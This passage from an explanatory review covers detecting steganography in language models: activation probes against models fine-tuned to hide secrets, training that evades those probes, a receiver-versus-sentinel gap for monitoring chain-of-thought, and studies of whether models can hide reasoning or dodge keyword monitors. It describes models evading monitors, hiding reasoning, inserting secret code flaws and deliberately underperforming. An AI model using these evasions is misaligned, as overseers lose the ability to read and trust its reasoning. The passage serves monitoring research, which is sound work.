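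A failed encoding can still leave a trace. If errors were independent across bits, recovering all 32 bits 2% of the time would mean that about 88% of the bits were correct (0.88³² ≈ 0.02), compared with 50% by chance.

### A threshold for each model

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Now You (Still) See Me* to five open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-14B. They trained each model to hide four-character secrets. The first group of tampered models passed on the complete secret in 38% to 62% of answers and got about 97% of the bits right. They also used a small neural network with one hidden layer alongside the ridge probe, because it can find patterns that a linear formula misses.

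Each model had its own threshold, the score that its clean version exceeded only 5% of the time when the same probes were repeatedly fitted to it. A tampered model counted as detected only if it exceeded its threshold at every tracked layer.

The ridge probe missed only Qwen3-14B and the neural probe missed only Llama-3.1-8B, so together they flagged all five models. Using both also raises the risk of false alarms. If each probe wrongly flags a clean model at most 5% of the time, an analyst who acts on a flag from either one will wrongly flag a clean model up to 10% of the time. The requirement to pass at every layer should lower this figure, but the size of the reduction depends on how correlated the layers' scores are. Five models are too few to show that two probes are enough.

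The team then showed that further training against such probes can hide the signal from both types while the encoding keeps working.

### Restoring detection with fixed wording

Detection worked again when the team made the prompts more alike. They attribute this to the evasive models mixing the secret with variation in the prompt's wording. For example, suppose the activations contain only a bit that is 1 when a secret bit s differs from a wording bit w. If w is equally often 0 and 1, this combined bit carries no information about s. If the wording is fixed, w is constant, so the combined bit is either always equal to s or always its opposite.

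In the team's simplified model, the part of the activations tied to the prompt's content must contain at least

H(S) − η − δ

bits of information about the secret. H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret, η is the variation that the wording still allows, and δ is the uncertainty that remains after the attacker decodes the answer. A random string of four printable characters has about 26 bits of uncertainty. If the wording allowed 10 bits of variation and the attacker was left with 1 bit of uncertainty, at least 15 bits would have to remain. A simple probe could still fail to extract them, because the bound doesn't say what form the information takes.

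To test the idea, Westphal and colleagues used templates such as "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" and changed only the words in brackets. As templated prompts replaced the varied ones in a batch of 2,000, the evasive models' scores rose clearly above those of their clean versions. Both types of probe then detected all five models. The encoding still delivered the complete secret in 52% to 77% of answers, so the earlier misses were failures of the detector.

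The clean versions had to answer the same template prompts for a fair comparison. When the team kept the prompt fixed and changed only the secret, even the clean models revealed a lot about the secret. A threshold set on varied prompts could therefore flag a clean model. The prompt is part of the cover source here too, but the analyst can choose it.

### Without a trusted clean version

Calibrating on each model avoids the mismatch caused by borrowing another model's threshold. In the scrambled-bit control, clean Llama scored 0.34 and clean Ministral 0.25, so a threshold set just above Ministral's score would have flagged clean Llama. Per-model calibration resembles the image analysts' strategy of using one detector for each source. The analyst can generate as many matched clean answers as are needed to set the threshold.

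The method depends on a clean copy that the analyst can trust. Someone who downloads a modified Llama can usually get the original from its developer. But if the supposedly clean copy contains the same tampering, both copies will score about the same and the method will miss it. A developer may also release only the finished model, or the model may have learned to hide messages during its original training, in which case no clean version ever existed. An older model from the same developer is a different source, so a threshold set on it may not carry over.

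One alternative is to train a single probe on many fine-tuned models, including harmless ones. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) did this for a related problem, in which customers fine-tune a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Their probe correctly classified 97% to more than 99% of harmful prompts in ciphers absent from its training data, including one from an unfamiliar family. It correctly passed more than 99% of the prompts from unfamiliar harmless fine-tunes.

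This is encouraging for models that share a base, but the test doesn't cover a new base, because every fine-tune started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe's training data also contained no harmless prompts written in cipher, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise ciphers, much as text detectors trained on human covers may learn to recognise machine writing. The probe was also used to detect harmful requests, not data hidden in answers.

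Some related detectors need no clean copy. The method in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses only measurements from the suspect model to find trigger words that switch on a planted behaviour. It found 99.3% of them on average at a 5% false-positive rate. Unlike a hidden message, which changes with every secret, a trigger is a fixed addition to the prompt.

An organisation could also try to remove the encoding without first detecting it. When Meier and colleagues fine-tuned their tampered models on about 1,500 ordinary examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and no secret was recovered in full. After 7,000 examples, the share was 50%, the same as guessing. They tested this on only one simple encoding, and an attacker might be able to train a more durable one.

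### When innocent fine-tuning moves the activations

A difference from a trusted base model is not necessarily a sign of tampering. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two base models to detect content such as harmful requests and personal data, then tested the unchanged probes after routine updates to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, rarely made the probes much worse. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and in about 14% it ended below 0.70.

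New probes recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the information was still in the activations but had moved. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running both versions of the model on the same prompts and learning a map from the new activations to the old ones. The map fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, but this method also requires the base model.

The steganography probes avoid part of this problem because the analyst fits new ones to each suspect model. But their threshold still comes from the base model, and innocent fine-tuning might make a secret easier to read from the activations. For example, if a company trained a model to repeat account numbers accurately, the model's activations might represent those numbers more strongly.

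Measuring how far the activations moved wouldn't settle the question. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), researchers restored a model's harmful abilities while moving its internal representations less than harmless fine-tuning did. The direction of movement can be more informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that differences from the base model's activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. Mixing other data into the training mostly removed these traces, so models built for experiments may be easier to detect than realistic ones. The steganography probes still worked on models trained on mixed data, which is some evidence that they detect more than the traces of narrow training.

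Neither steganography paper tested its probes on innocently fine-tuned models, so the 5% false-positive rate applies only to unmodified ones. A control experiment would fine-tune the same base models on the ordinary part of the training data, without hidden messages, and give them the same prompts and secrets. If these models scored like their base models, the existing thresholds would work for that kind of fine-tuning. If they scored higher, researchers would need to set the threshold using a range of innocently fine-tuned models instead.

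## Monitoring a model's reasoning without a reference for clean text

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads it may detect a harmful plan before the model acts on it. This check fails if the model can reason about one thing in text that appears to be about another. The model would then be both Alice and Bob, writing a hidden message and reading it a few sentences later.

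Most of the detectors described so far compare a text with a sample of clean text, and nobody has such a sample for a model's reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, points out that collecting one would be circular, because an analyst would first have to know which reasoning contains hidden information. A model's training also determines how it reasons, so an older model is a different cover source from its successor.

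Strange wording is a poor indicator of whether a model's text contains hidden reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes used odd words in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether they carried any meaning or were a harmless by-product of training. Well-hidden reasoning might look completely normal.

Anthropic has tried to create the missing reference by having another model paraphrase a model's reasoning. Its researchers then train one copy of the original base model on the reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the exact wording carried hidden content, the copy trained on the paraphrases should perform worse.

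Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on loan summaries with six kinds of planted code. With a prompt adapted from Anthropic's, five of the six codes largely survived, and a trained decoder was still right 84% to 100% of the time. A more aggressive prompt weakened four of the codes but also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. If performance is the same with the original and the paraphrased text, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived. If performance is worse with the paraphrased text, the paraphrasing may have removed only ordinary information.

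### Comparing usefulness

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much a text helps its readers perform a task. Hidden content serves some purpose, so it should help a reader who can decode it more than one who can't. Their test compares a receiver with a sentinel. For hidden reasoning, the receiver is the suspect model itself. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt a task with known answers, with and without the suspect text.

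Let X be the task, Y the correct answer, Z the text, and U the best average score a party can achieve. The usable information in the text is the improvement it brings:

I(Z → Y) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two parties' improvements:

gap = I_receiver − I_sentinel

The normalised gap is this gap divided by I_receiver. It is 0 when both parties benefit equally and 1 when only the receiver benefits. Under the definition, any positive gap counts as steganography.

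In one of the paper's experiments, for example, the task was school mathematics, and the sentinel received the reasoning with about half of its words scrambled.

| | Correct without the text | Correct with the text | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 32.1% | 90.9% | 58.8 points |
| Sentinel | 32.4% | 67.3% | 34.9 points |

The gap is 58.8 − 34.9 = 23.9 points. The normalised gap is 23.9/58.8, or about 0.41, so the sentinel missed about two fifths of the text's usefulness.

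The older definition of security, relative to a cover distribution, is a special case. Suppose the task is to tell covers from stego texts, with equal numbers of each, and the receiver is always right. The receiver's accuracy is then 1/2 above chance, and the best possible sentinel's is d/2 above chance, where d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. The normalised gap is 1 − d, which equals 1 for a perfectly secure scheme. An analyst couldn't use this task on a model's reasoning, because scoring it requires labelled covers, but with other tasks the analyst can detect even a perfectly secure message through its effect on the receiver's answers.

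The gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, so a single decisive bit can produce a large one, while a watermark that only identifies the model's maker produces none.

### Tests with planted codes

Because models had shown little ability to hide reasoning on their own, Anwar and colleagues inserted the codes themselves. In the mathematics test, the receiver and sentinel were both the open model Qwen2.5-14B. The receiver always read the plain reasoning, while the sentinel read a version with a set share of the words scrambled. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the gap grew smoothly from about −1 to 59 points. The same happened with multiple-choice questions and with puzzles about a series of coin flips. The measure thus responds to how much of the reasoning the sentinel can't read, but the receiver never had to decode anything in these tests.

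The team then trained small models to use codewords in the coin puzzles. When the receiver had four codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that had none of them and 0.29 for one that had two. When the receiver had two codewords, the gap was 0.70 for a sentinel that had neither. The sentinels with gaps of 0.29 and 0.70 each lacked two codewords, so the number of missing codewords doesn't predict the gap.

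A more realistic test used GPT-4.1, fine-tuned to reason in a cipher. The model solved programming problems while secretly adding a flaw that a specific input would trigger, and the task was to find that input from the reasoning.

| Training examples | Inputs found by the receiver | Found by a GPT-4.1 sentinel | Found by a GPT-5 sentinel | Normalised gap, GPT-4.1 | Normalised gap, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
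| 2,000 | 49% | 52% | 33% | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 87% | 80% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The last row doesn't support Anwar and colleagues' conclusion that the gap rises steadily as the receiver gets better at the cipher. The receiver found far fewer inputs after 6,000 examples than after 5,000, and the normalised gap rose only because it is divided by the receiver's improvement, which was much smaller. Before normalisation, the gap fell from 56 to 24 percentage points for GPT-5 and from 9 to 5 for GPT-4.1. The figures in that row are also consistent with a test set of only 17 cases, run five times.

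The loan summaries come closest to a detection test. Without the code, nobody could predict the loan decisions with more than about 70% accuracy. The receivers, which knew the code, were always right. A sentinel trained on ordinary summaries was 68% accurate on ordinary summaries. The receivers beat it by 27 to 52 points on all six kinds of coded summary, so the gap revealed every code, including two that neither paraphrasing prompt could remove. All six kinds contained a planted code, so these results don't provide a false-positive rate.

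The gap can also serve as a training target for making reasoning easier to read. The team trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without making the receiver's answers worse. On the coin puzzles, the sentinel's improvement rose from about 4 points to 48, and the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06.

### How a sentinel can mislead

The method uses the sentinel as its reference instead of a clean corpus. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a different sentinel gives a different gap. A poorly chosen sentinel can cause the method to miss a code or make ordinary text look coded.

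The mathematics test shows that a weak sentinel can hide a gap. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, solved only 15% of the problems alone, so plain reasoning helped it more than it helped the receiver, and the gap was −19 points. With a quarter of the words scrambled, the gap was −2.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 5.2 for the larger sentinel, so an analyst using the smaller model would have found nothing suspicious.

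A weak sentinel can also create a gap even when nobody has hidden anything. In an example from the paper, the correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the text gives that number with random noise added. A receiver that picks the nearer number is right 69% of the time. A sentinel too limited to use the text always answers 1 and is right half the time, so the gap is 19 points.

Refusals have a similar effect. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when given the enciphered reasoning, so refusals account for part of its large gaps.

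Ordinary cover-source mismatch can also affect the result. On one kind of coded loan summary, the sentinel's accuracy was 48% instead of the expected 68%. Those summaries were longer and more analytical than the ones it had trained on, and it approved nearly every loan. When the sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap shrank from 52 points to 35, so about a third of the original gap had come from the change of style.

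Anwar and colleagues reply that a false gap shows that the sentinel is unsuitable. They recommend trying several sentinels, since a gap that persists with more capable ones is stronger evidence of hidden content. This is sensible, but the more advanced sentinel in the cipher test, GPT-5, gave the more misleading result. There may also be no trusted model as capable as a developer's newest one. A close relative might be as capable but also understand its hidden code, as GPT-4.1 could read much of the cipher that its fine-tuned copy used.

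### The receiver and the task

The analyst also has to measure how well the receiver can use the text. If the prompt doesn't bring out the receiver's full ability, the measured improvement will be too small and the gap may disappear. This is a particular risk when one AI agent writes to another and the analyst has to use a stand-in for the real recipient.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of stand-in can matter. The researchers gave three models the same 158 texts, each with a message that a simple program could recover. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. On another set of 72 texts, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered 5 messages with the original instructions and 57 when the instructions explained how to extract them, but an analyst who doesn't know the code can't write such instructions.

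A suspect model might also do badly on purpose to close the gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that ignoring its own reasoning would look suspicious, so the model would have to lower its performance to the sentinel's level and no further. The analyst can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels. This defence hasn't been tested against a model trying to beat it.

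The third choice is the task. In one experiment, the team scrambled the words in the reasoning but left the numbers readable. Even with every word scrambled, the gap for finding the right answer to the multiple-choice questions was only 2.5 points, because the numbers were enough. Some of the texts also contained sentences, added by the team, in which the model remarked that it was being tested. The gap for identifying those texts was 37 points. An analyst who checked only the answers would have concluded that the reasoning was almost entirely readable.

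No fixed set of tasks solves this completely. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, some hidden content would produce no gap on those tasks but a positive gap on another. The test also misses content that becomes useful only later, or only together with information the test leaves out.

They reply that analysts should use many tasks, each based on a specific threat. Adding a task never lets more content escape, and content that escapes every task must be useless for every purpose tested. This works well when the analyst knows which harms to look for, such as a secret flaw in a program, but it offers little protection against a purpose nobody has thought of. They suggest that future versions might compare the two parties' outputs without a set task, although differences in style could then be mistaken for differences in information.

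### Whether models can hide their reasoning

All the codes in these tests were planted, so the tests don't show whether a real model could reason in hidden form. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish three abilities: hiding a given message, reasoning in a code that is unreadable but obviously a code, and reasoning inside text that looks innocent. Only the last is hidden reasoning, and they report that nobody has yet observed it in a production model.

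*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether prompting alone could get models to reason in ways hidden in ordinary text. Five Claude and GPT models had to solve one problem secretly while writing an ordinary answer to another question. An attempt counted only if the model got the secret problem right, escaped a monitor, and failed the same problem both when answering at once and when writing meaningless filler first. Requiring both failures ruled out problems the model could solve without reasoning hidden in the text. The success rate was usually zero and never exceeded 11% for any model and type of problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with filler that it couldn't solve secretly, and it solved none secretly that it couldn't also solve with filler.

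Hiding a given message was much easier. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 34 models and could hide eight single digits without error. With single digits, the monitor detected only about one in a hundred of its messages. Accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 55% over three successive versions of Claude Opus, so results for older models may understate what newer ones can do.

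Karpov reviews earlier work that supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that ten models could reason accurately only in the simplest of 28 ciphers. Roger (2025) tested Claude 3.7 with the paraphrasing method and found no encoded reasoning, but this is weak evidence because paraphrasing can leave a code intact.

Prompting can't show what a model might learn in training, so Schulz and colleagues also trained models. With most kinds of cover text, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, quickly taught models to hide messages and to reason in an obvious code, but not to hide their reasoning. Training on worked examples sometimes taught models to hide their reasoning, but it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as learning to hide a message, and some models never learned.

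The result changed when the cover task's answers naturally contained many arbitrary choices. On that task, GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that could hide its reasoning with instructions and examples alone. It answered 92% of the secret problems correctly, compared with 46% without any written reasoning. A large Qwen model trained on the same task learned to use a supplied code even though the reward depended only on its final answer. A model's failure to hide its reasoning in one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that it would fail in another.

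Schulz and colleagues used the models' visible answers and switched off the separate reasoning, which models have less control over. Their results show what models can learn, but not how likely models are to learn it in ordinary training.

Developers can unintentionally create pressure on models to hide their reasoning. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for correct answers and used a monitor that penalised any string from a fixed list in their reasoning. The models replaced the listed strings but otherwise reasoned as before. In one task, the researchers extended the list twice, eventually to about 70 entries, and each time the model settled on a substitute that wasn't listed. In another, the models also replaced names that the training had never penalised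 or even included.

A monitor that checks only for a fixed list of known signs may miss the same plan expressed in other words. In these experiments, the substitutes influenced the model's answers. When the researchers began the reasoning on every coin puzzle with the same substitute, whether or not it matched the coin's true side, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing. However, only one of the three main runs on those puzzles learned a substitute, and Schulz and colleagues note that the reasoning remained legible. A monitor that read for meaning might therefore have detected the plan.
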